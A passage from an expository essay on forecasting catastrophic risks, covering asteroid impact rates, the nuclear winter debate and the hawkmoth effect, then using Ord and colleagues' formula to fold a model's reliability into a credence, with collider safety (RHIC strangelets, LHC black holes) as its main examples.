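Astronomers can check that row by another method. Telescope surveys have found nearly all the asteroids of this size that come near the Earth, roughly 900 of them, and their orbits imply an impact about once in half a million years. The formula therefore makes such impacts look six or seven times too rare. If the exponent were −0.8 instead of −0.9, with the same rate at 5 kilotons, the interval in the last row would fall to about 630,000 years. A slope that is slightly wrong makes little difference among fireballs but a large one over seven powers of ten. (The surveys also show that the true curve bends, so no single exponent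 is right for all sizes.)

For a forecast about something nobody has ever seen, an error of that size is small. It is small because the assumptions behind the extrapolation are roughly true:

- Large and small asteroids have a common origin. Collisions in the asteroid belt break big bodies into little ones, and gravity sends some of both towards the Earth.
- No sudden gap or excess separates the observed sizes from the dangerous ones.
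- The rate of impacts has stayed fairly steady. Craters on the Moon give a rough check on this over a very long period.

Nobody's behaviour affects the rate either, at least until someone learns to deflect asteroids.

The formula covers only how often impacts happen. A fireball doesn't affect the world's harvests, but an asteroid a kilometre across could throw enough dust into the upper atmosphere to cool the whole planet. Scientists need a second model to estimate that damage, and the 300 flashes don't test it. In the early 1980s, several of the people who had modelled dust from impacts went on to model smoke from burning cities.

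### The 1983 model of nuclear winter

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science* in December 1983 that became known by their initials, TTAPS. It was one of the studies behind the warning that a large nuclear exchange could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) summarises that warning.

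The prediction has several steps. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires turn wood, plastic and fuel into soot. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. It absorbs sunlight there for months or years, so the ground below cools. Crops then fail for lack of warmth, light and rain.

For wars of several thousand megatons, TTAPS found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to carry warmth from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included these winds and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". The last step in the argument came from a separate paper by a group of biologists. Its lead author was Paul Ehrlich, whose forecasts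 about overpopulation had already gone wrong.

### Kuwait and Pinatubo

In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan and Turco had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to spread across southern Asia and damage its harvests. The wells burned for months, but this did not happen. Sagan later wrote that it was pitch black at noon around the Persian Gulf and that temperatures there fell by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke reached the stratosphere.

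Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who used aircraft to study the smoke that spring, gave four reasons for its small effect on the rest of the world. The fires produced fewer particles than forecasters had expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high, and did not stay in the air for long. The last two are connected, because rain washes out smoke that stays low.

Defenders of the nuclear winter theory reply that burning wells are a poor model of a burning city. The wells were separate fires spread over a wide area, whereas a firestorm concentrates its heat and drives air upwards much more strongly. This difference is real, and it limits what the failed forecast shows about cities. But the warning depended on the wells being similar enough to a city for a forecast. If the Asian harvest had failed, many people would have counted that as a success for the theory, so the failed forecast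 has to count against it to some extent.

It doesn't count against atmospheric modelling in general. A British Met Office team also modelled the Kuwaiti smoke in 1991 and was about right in predicting severe effects near the wells and little effect on the Asian monsoon. The two forecasts differed mainly over how much smoke would rise high enough to matter.

The 1991 Kuwait oil fires put too little soot into the stratosphere to test the next step in the model, which is calculating how much particles there cool the planet. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines that June did test it, by putting millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a thin haze. Hansen's group at NASA predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. That is good evidence that climate models can calculate the cooling from stratospheric particles.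 However, the test covers only part of the physics, because sulphate droplets mostly reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it and heats the surrounding air.

### Smoke from forest fires

Soot could also rise by absorbing sunlight, which warms the smoke and makes the air around it expand. This self-lofting is an important part of the modern case for nuclear winter because it would carry smoke from the top of the layer where weather occurs to heights where it could stay for years.

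Forest fires in western Canada in August 2017 provided a test. Their heat created thunderstorms that carried smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu, Toon and colleagues reported in 2019 that the smoke then rose to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Their model matched the rate of ascent when they assumed that about 2% of the smoke was black carbon, the dark part of soot. One swirling cloud of smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20, about a thousand kilometres across, climbed even higher, to around 35 kilometres.

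So smoke does loft itself once it is high enough. The Canadian fires also showed that the model needed correcting, because the smoke disappeared 40% sooner than a standard simulation had predicted. The simulation did not include chemical reactions in the stratosphere that seem to destroy the organic part of smoke. City soot may contain less organic material, so the same correction can't be applied to it directly.

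The difference in scale is also large. The Canadian fires put up to about 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2%, or up to about 6,000 tonnes, was black carbon. A much-studied scenario for a war between India and Pakistan assumes 5 million tonnes, over 800 times as much. For a war between the United States and Russia, the usual figure is 150 million tonnes, or 25,000 times as much. A denser cloud should absorb more heat and rise at least as readily, but it may also cause effects too weak to detect in a thinner one.

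Forest fires are also weaker evidence about the previous step, in which smoke rises from the ground to 12 kilometres. They prove that fires can push smoke that high in the right weather, but most large forest fires don't, and apartment blocks are a different fuel from trees.

### Robock and Toon against Reisner

The main dispute of recent years is over that earlier step. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred bombs, each about the size of the one used on Hiroshima. They assumed the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere and used a climate model to simulate the effects. In the simulation, the average global temperature fell by 1.25 °C and was still half a degree lower ten years later.

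Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reworked the scenario in 2018. They first put 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up in their own climate model and got a climate effect similar to Robock's. Then they simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority of it never rose above weather systems. With the soot at those lower heights, none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

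The amount of soot that could do lasting harm depends heavily on how high the soot rises. If, for illustration, only 5% of the soot in Reisner's simulation got above the weather, that would be about 185,000 tonnes, compared with Robock's 5 million. Those amounts differ by a factor of 27, although the two groups' figures for soot production differ by a factor of 1.35.

Robock and Toon replied that Reisner's group had simulated a district with too little fuel for a crowded South Asian city. They also said that the fire simulation stopped too early and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which helps a plume rise. Reisner's group ran more simulations with denser fuel and stood by its conclusion. In 2020 a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that smoke from densely built areas, which have more fuel, could reach the upper troposphere and cool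 the climate, while smoke from lightly built areas stayed low and rain soon washed it out.

The Livermore result makes it hard to accept either side's conclusion for all cities. It also makes part of the argument measurable, since it depends on how much combustible material modern cities contain and how much of it would burn. The Second World War provides only limited evidence on this. The bomb on Hiroshima started a firestorm and the one on Nagasaki did not, so even the first link in the predicted chain, from bomb to firestorm, isn't automatic.

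| Link | Most relevant test | Effect on confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs start large city fires | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Supports it, but not for every city |
| Fires produce enough dark soot | Kuwait | Weakens it somewhat: fewer and paler particles than expected |
| Soot rises to the edge of the stratosphere | Kuwait; Canada and Australia | Weakens it for scattered fires; shows that it can happen in the right weather |
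| Soot lifts itself and stays up | Canada and Australia | Supports it, with a shorter lifetime than one model predicted |
| Particles in the stratosphere cool the ground | Pinatubo | Supports it strongly, though with sulphate instead of soot |
| Cooling destroys harvests | The cold summer of 1816, after the eruption of Tambora | Supports it for one bad year, not for many in a row |

A critic who cites only Kuwait and a defender who cites only the Canadian smoke can both be reporting the facts correctly, because they are citing different rows of the table. No test in the table covers smoke rising from a large modern city on fire, and a good result for the cooling can't substitute for that test.

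The final estimate also tends to leave out uncertainty about early links in the chain. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people. The estimate takes the 150 million tonnes of soot as given, so it doesn't include the chance that most of the soot stays low in the atmosphere. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, describe the same problem in research on the effects of global warming. Researchers usually take their inputs from within the range of climate model results, which leaves out the IPCC's allowance for errors in those models.

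### The National Academies' report

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of the atmospheric effects, apart from fallout, of "plausible scenarios for nuclear war" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The report, published in June 2025, covers four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges. It traces the effects from fuel and fire through rising smoke to the climate and society.

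The National Academies committee found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage, which currently limit anyone's ability to model the effects of a nuclear war. It did not endorse one model over the others. It recommended that American agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same problem and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that panel members at the launch also asked researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

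Such comparisons should help with the dispute between Robock and Reisner, because the groups have so far used different cities, fuels and weather. If they all simulated the same district in the same weather, they could find out which assumption makes their results differ. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could share a mistake about how concrete buildings burn. Measurements of real fires in built-up areas would be a better check for that mistake.

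The advice about extreme cases suits a planner who wants to know the most likely result. It is less suitable for someone worried about human survival, because extreme cases, even if improbable, may account for most of the expected deaths. Gaps in the evidence don't justify assuming either that the smoke will stay low or that it will rise.

### When the equations are slightly wrong

A model can pass every test in a table like the one above even if its equations are only approximately right. Scientists usually assume that a small error in the equations causes a small error in the forecast. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013) argue in *Laplace's Demon and Climate Change* that this assumption can fail badly in nonlinear models, where effects are not proportional to their causes. They argue that it can fail even when the forecaster gives probabilities instead of a single answer.

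Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's share will be

4x(1 − x)

while the true rule is

4x(1 − x) × [0.9 + 0.08 × (1 + x − x²)]

(The 2013 paper prints the last bracket with its signs reversed. The version here matches the numbers that the paper reports.) Over a single week the two rules never differ by more than 0.005, or half a per cent of the pond's capacity. Here is what happens if both start from a pond that is 30% full:

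| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who had scored this model for six weeks would have been very pleased with it.

Nobody can count fish exactly, so a cautious forecaster would start from a range of values. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 points, clustered around the true starting value, and used the share of points that ended up in each part of the range as the probability of that part. After four weeks the two sets of probabilities still overlapped fairly well, but after eight they barely overlapped, and the forecaster would have given a probability near zero to what was about to happen. When they repeated this from 2,048 different starting clusters, the forecaster's probabilities at week eight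 were close to the true ones only about a quarter of the time. In almost half the cases they were about as wrong as in the first example.

The researchers also imagined a casino that takes bets on the fish at odds based on the forecaster's probabilities. The casino starts with £1 million, and its customers know nothing about ponds and follow simple betting rules. In repeated simulations, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40 rounds.

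Frigg and colleagues were ultimately criticising a British government project that forecast local climate decades ahead. For example, the project gave a probability of 0.5 to a fall of 20–30% in London's rainfall in 2080. They doubt that anyone should design a reservoir around such a figure. Others have named the problem the hawkmoth effect, which *Climate modelling and structural stability* explains as a play on the butterfly effect. A tiny error in the model's equations grows until it ruins the forecast, as a tiny error in the starting conditions does in the butterfly effect.

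Frigg and colleagues claim that the problem is general, and support this with a theorem about chaotic models. The theorem implies that if such a model is imperfect, none of its possible histories will match observations of the real system for ever. But it doesn't establish whether the mismatch will appear in a week or in ten thousand years, or whether it will be large enough to matter.

Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg raise this kind of objection in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They accept that errors in a model's structure seem in some cases to ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does. But they argue that the pond is not typical, that the mathematical result is less general than its supporters claim, and that scientists have to judge each model separately. Frigg and Smith, two of the original researchers, reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022)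 that these criticisms fail. However, they make their claim conditional on a model being structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change to its equations can change its behaviour completely.

With that condition, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The pond example shows that a model with an excellent short record and nearly correct equations can still give bad probabilities later, but not that most catastrophe models behave this way. Even in the pond, the two sets of probabilities look similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, once each has settled into its long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues reply that other systems may not settle in this way, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern while carbon dioxide is rising. That is a fair warning about predictions of London's rainfall in a particular decade. It is less worrying for the planet's average temperature, which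 depends largely on how much energy comes in and goes out, and which climate models have predicted well for a given forcing.

The links in the nuclear winter prediction probably differ in the same way. In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and colleagues ran two climate models with the same 150 million tonnes of soot, and both produced similar changes in temperature and rainfall, so the cooling doesn't seem to depend on the fine detail of the equations. But the height of the smoke seems to depend on what modellers assume about fuel and moisture, since the groups that simulated fires reached opposite conclusions.

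The dam engineers could run a similar check by replacing their formula for how wet earth gives way with two or three others that fit the laboratory data equally well. If the estimated probability of a burst stays near 1%, the choice of formula matters little, although all the formulas may share an error. If the estimates range from 1% to 20%, the engineers should give the council the whole range, even if the model has predicted leaks well.

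## Turning the model's reliability into a credence

Suppose the dam council has reviewed the model's record, considered how leaks differ from bursts, and decided there is a 60% chance the model is adequate for this question. The model gives a 90% chance that the dam will burst within ten years. The council still can't tell how strongly to believe the dam will burst, because it also needs to know how likely a burst is if the model is inadequate.

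### The formula

Ord and colleagues combine the three numbers in one formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the prediction is sound, so that P(A) is the model's reliability. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these two cases never overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

Writing each term as a product, as for the steps of a scenario, gives

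P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. All of this follows from the rules of probability, so people who disagree about a risk have to disagree about the numbers that go into the formula.

A risk assessment supplies only P(X|A). In the example that Ord and colleagues use, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. They think the catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and give it another one in a thousand:

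0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be about a thousand times as likely to have been flawed as sound.

One in a billion is the confidence inside the argument, and one in a million is the confidence outside it, which allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. The two can differ even when the confidence inside the argument is exactly zero, because the argument shows that the event is impossible only if everything in the argument is right.

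People can easily confuse the risk a model implies with the overall risk, which also depends on the chance that the model is wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reviewed the Los Alamos analysis and found strong physical arguments against a runaway fire but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. If the analysis was right, it justified great confidence that the atmosphere would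 not catch fire, but putting a figure on the risk would also have required an estimate of the chance that the analysis was wrong, which it did not include.

### Belief as a straight line

The formula is easier to read with the terms rearranged. Write r for the reliability, m for the model's own figure and b for the background probability, P(X|not-A):

P(X) = b + r × (m − b)

Plotted against reliability, this is a straight line. It runs from b, when the model is worthless, to m, when the model is certainly sound, so its slope is m − b. If the council uses its base rate of one in five hundred for b, its credence in a burst is 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.898, or about 54%.

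The table shows the credence that results from a 90% prediction at various reliabilities and background probabilities.

| Reliability | Background 0 | Background 0.2% | Background 10% | Background 50% | Background 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.2% | 18% | 54% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 27.1% | 34% | 62% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 54% | 54.1% | 58% | 74% | 92% |
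| 90% | 81% | 81.0% | 82% | 86% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Credence is proportional to reliability only in the first column, where doubling the reliability from 30% to 60% doubles the credence. With a background probability of 10%, the same change raises the credence from 34% to 58%, and with 50%, from 62% to 74%. In the last column, greater reliability lowers the credence because the model predicts less risk than one would expect without it. Greater reliability would also lower the council's credence if a second engineer's model gave the dam only a one in ten thousand chance of bursting. The credence would be about 0.1% at a reliability of 50% and 0.03% at 90%.

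The proportional answer is more accurate in the second column. When the background probability is tiny and the model's figure is large, multiplying the figure by the reliability gives nearly the right result unless the reliability is very low. But people often put the wrong reliability into the formula in such cases.

### What a warning does to reliability

Suppose a model predicts whether a dam will burst within ten years. Of 100,000 dams, 100 will burst in that time, a base rate of 0.1%. The model predicts a burst for 90% of the dams that will burst and, by mistake, for 5% of those that will hold.

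| | Will burst | Will hold |
|---|---|---|
| All dams | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarm sounds | 90 | 4,995 |

The alarm sounds for 5,085 dams and 90 of them burst, so the credence in a burst after a warning should be about 1.8%. That is eighteen times the base rate but still very low. However, the alarm is right about 95% of all dams, and a council that heard only this figure could easily take a warning to mean that a burst is 95% likely.

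To see how this fits the straight line, suppose the alarms come in two kinds. A sound alarm warns of every burst and gives no false warnings. A defective one goes off for a third of dams, whatever their condition. If 85% of the alarms are sound, the two kinds together produce exactly the figures in the table. But only 85 of the 5,085 warnings come from sound alarms, so an alarm that was 85% likely to be sound before it went off is only 1.7% likely to be sound afterwards. Putting 1.7% into the formula, with m = 1 and b = 0.001, gives the same 1.8%.

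The formula must use the model's reliability after it has made this prediction. When a model predicts something very improbable, the prediction is evidence that the model may be defective. The more readily a defective model predicts disaster, the stronger this evidence is. If the defective alarms went off for only one dam in a thousand, a warning would leave the reliability at 85%. The council's 60% may be far too high if it is based on the model's record before the warning.

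Improving the alarm's hit rate would hardly help. Even if the alarm caught every burst, the chance of a burst after a warning would still be only 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that chance to 15%. The false alarm rate is also easier to measure, because engineers can count false alarms on the many dams that hold, while they need actual bursts to measure the hit rate.

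### How often arguments turn out to be wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model specifies where the asteroid is, how fast it moves and which other bodies pull on it, and the calculation works out its path. Each part can fail, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

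If the three probabilities were 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument would be 98.4% reliable. As in Parker's account, a theory only has to be adequate for the purpose, so Newton's is good enough for most asteroids even though it isn't exactly true. The formula assumes that arithmetic errors are independent of flaws in the theory or the model.

Calculations go wrong more often than most people expect. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Ord and colleagues estimate from studies of hospital drug charts that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though patients' lives depend on getting it right. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of one per thousand simple calculations.

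The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test allowed for some uncertainty by predicting a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the role of lithium-7, which turned out to contribute much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Using a range of inputs, or deliberately pessimistic ones, doesn't protect against a process that the model leaves out.

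Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat and got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. The error was in his theory, which left out the heat that radioactive decay produces inside the Earth. Nobody knew about that heat at the time, so building the model more carefully would not have corrected the error.

Retractions of scientific papers give a rough estimate of how often whole arguments are seriously flawed. In a database of biomedical research, about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. They accept that the rate may be lower in the hard sciences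 than in applied fields.

Many errors don't change an argument's conclusion. Kent's 2003 paper mistakenly doubled one of the probabilities it criticised. He corrected the figure twelve years later, after a reader queried it, and noted that the error made no difference to his argument. P(A) should therefore reflect the chance of an error large enough to change the conclusion, which depends on the argument's safety margin. For example, a bridge that can carry fifty times its load will survive a twofold error in the engineer's calculations.

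### The hardest number to estimate

Error rates give some evidence about how often arguments fail, but we have much less evidence about P(X|not-A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because reports rarely estimate it. Small changes in this guess can have large effects on the overall probability. The table keeps the report's one-in-a-billion estimate and its one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and changes only P(X|not-A).

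| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who chooses the last row has a credence 50,000 times as high as someone who chooses the second row, even though both accept the report's calculation and agree on how likely it is to be flawed.

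It can help to list the ways the argument might be wrong. A misplaced decimal point probably leaves the true risk fairly close to the calculated one, but if the basic theory is false, the true risk could be almost anything. Suppose that nine flaws in ten are slips that leave a risk of one in a million, and the tenth is a failure of the theory that leaves a risk of one in a hundred. The average risk given a flaw is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the cases where the theory fails.

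A base rate is a reasonable first guess for the background probability, as it was for the dam, but it can mislead because discovering a flaw in the model may also provide evidence about the danger. If the dam model is wrong because someone entered last year's rainfall, the council can go back to one in five hundred. But if it is wrong because the engineers have found an old, unmapped tunnel under the dam, the council should put the probability well above that.

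### The safety of the first collider

Physicists have had to make these judgements about two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. The main worry about RHIC was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert whatever it touched into strange matter.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote at Brookhaven's request, explains that a disaster would require four things: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last for a while, those lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The review gives theoretical reasons to think each of these unlikely and rests its case on those reasons.

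The Moon provides further evidence because it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ collisions between fast iron nuclei and iron on its surface have not turned it into strange matter. Kent shows that this evidence is easy to misread. On the most cautious assumptions in the first version of the review, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon if a disaster at RHIC were practically certain. If the chance of a disaster is p, the Moon's chance of surviving is therefore about e^(−10,000p).

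| Chance of a disaster at RHIC | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
|---|---|
| Near 1 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

The Moon's survival rules out a large risk but is compatible with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the review nevertheless described a bound of that size as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the phrase, improved their bound tenfold, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

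A second group, the physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. They said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so if the risk were at the bound, there would be one expected catastrophe and a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed by the end.

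Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and he says it is zero if current theory is correct. But the limits also depend on assumptions. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), examines ways strangelets could evade them. For example, if only collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energies could make strangelets, and these always emerged at rest relative to the collision, then strangelets made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might break up before settling on the Moon. The Moon's survival would then not be evidence that RHIC is safe. Jaffe and colleagues find such assumptions very contrived, and reply that no limit is possible if one is willing to assume arbitrarily bad physics.

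That reply is fair as a point about physics, but the formula requires a probability that the assumptions are wrong, and the word "contrived" doesn't provide one. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the argument of Dar, De Rujula and Heinz. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, about 150,000 times the bound of 2 in 100 million.

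Attempts to correct these arguments have also been disputed. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had overlooked the observation selection effect, and offered their own limit on the risk of one in a trillion a year. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005) argues that their method contains a basic error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the Earth's late formation. (The objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would also sterilise a region before it had any planets.) Kent adds that their limit uses the more favourable of the figures in the Brookhaven review, and that the most cautious one would make it a hundred times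 weaker. Thomas would say that survivors never needed to correct for the selection effect. These disputes don't make RHIC dangerous, but they count against treating such safety arguments as 99.9999% reliable.

### Black holes at the LHC

The safety case for the LHC also kept changing, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider would be able to make a black hole for the foreseeable future. By 2001 other physicists were discussing how to study the black holes that the LHC might make if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any such black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. A well-regarded scientist questioned the theory of this radiation the next year, and CERN commissioned new work that did not rely on it.

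A conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it change deserves some suspicion. John Ellis, first author of CERN's 2008 safety review, told *Physics World* that the reviews had no scientific motivation and called the result a "foregone conclusion". If the reviewers would have declared the LHC safe whether or not it was, their declaration is no more informative than a warning from someone who always predicts collapse. An outsider then has to rely on the reviewers' arguments, which other physicists can check.

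Few outsiders can do that. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considers how a judge should handle a request for a court order to stop the LHC. Almost every expert witness has a stake in the answer, if only because physicists' careers depend on physics and a black hole would threaten everyone. Johnson suggests that the judge look for defects in the underlying theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias. Checking for these problems is a way to estimate P(A) from outside the argument.

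The safety arguments improved. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculate in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions the LHC's experiments would make in their lifetime. The comparison is incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and, if it had no electric charge, might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC could make slow ones that stay.

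Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, close this gap with a series of arguments, each of which supposes that the earlier ones have failed:

- Black holes can form at the LHC only if extra dimensions make gravity much stronger at very short distances.
- If they do form, they should decay almost at once.
- If they don't decay, they should mostly keep an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and both are still here.
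- If they somehow lose their charge without decaying, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. Below 20 nanometres, they would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do any serious damage to the Earth.
- Above 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

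The last two arguments overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano also chose the least favourable assumptions they could, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They add a similar argument from the survival of neutron stars, which are even denser.

### When a second argument helps

A series like this can greatly reduce the remaining doubt, but only if the arguments don't fail together. Suppose each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. In the middle column of the table, the flaws are independent, while in the last column one in ten of them is a mistake that all the arguments share.

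| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third argument adds almost nothing if it shares a mistake with the first two. How much each new argument adds depends on the chance that it fails given that the previous ones have failed. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon and the stars relies on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so the two are not independent.

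The LHC arguments do better in one respect, because the mistake that would ruin the second argument on the list makes the third one stronger. Black holes would lose their charge by a process that rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the evidence from the Earth and the Sun would apply. The argument from white dwarfs depends mainly on how gravity works at distances much larger than the black hole, where scientists have tested their theories well. The people behind the arguments are less independent than the physics, since Mangano helped write both the white dwarf paper and CERN's review.

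Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but in 2008 they didn't think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that people would tolerate a risk of 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the safety case was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

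The list above supplies part of such an argument. Even if the safety case is flawed, the LHC might not be able to make a black hole, and most physicists think it somewhat unlikely that it could. If there is a 10% chance that it could, and a 1% chance, given a flawed safety case, that the black holes would then be stable, neutral and fast-growing, the background probability is 0.1%, just within the limit. Both figures are invented, and raising the second to 2% would put the result above the limit. Ord and colleagues were right that someone needed to estimate this number, but their example is weak evidence that the risk was too high.

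The LHC's operation since 2009 without incident is very little evidence against a one in a million chance that it would destroy the world, because the world would almost certainly have survived a risk that small.

### Three objections

Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, because it moves the credence towards the background probability. It raises an estimate of one in a billion only because nearly any background probability is higher than that. If a model that is 90% reliable puts the probability of disaster at 99%, and the background probability is 10%, the credence falls to about 90%.

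Doubt about a prediction may not lower its probability much, however. Suppose a specialist is 99% confident that a bank's new software has a serious security hole. If he is wrong about where the hole is, the software may well have a different one, since new programs usually do. With a background probability of 95%, allowing for his possible error lowers the estimate only to 98.6%. Anyone who objects that he might be wrong should therefore also say what is likely to happen if he is.

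Another objection is that the method would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it, so the two risks cancel. That works for pencils because the background probability is the same whatever you do. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen. Kent answers a similar complaint by saying that people should not assume a cautious policy is unworkable until someone shows which activities it would rule out. He thinks more research before RHIC started could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on its risk a great deal.

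Finally, the argument applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They accept this and work out the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is flawed and that people should take safety reports at face value. The credence in their first example is then

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

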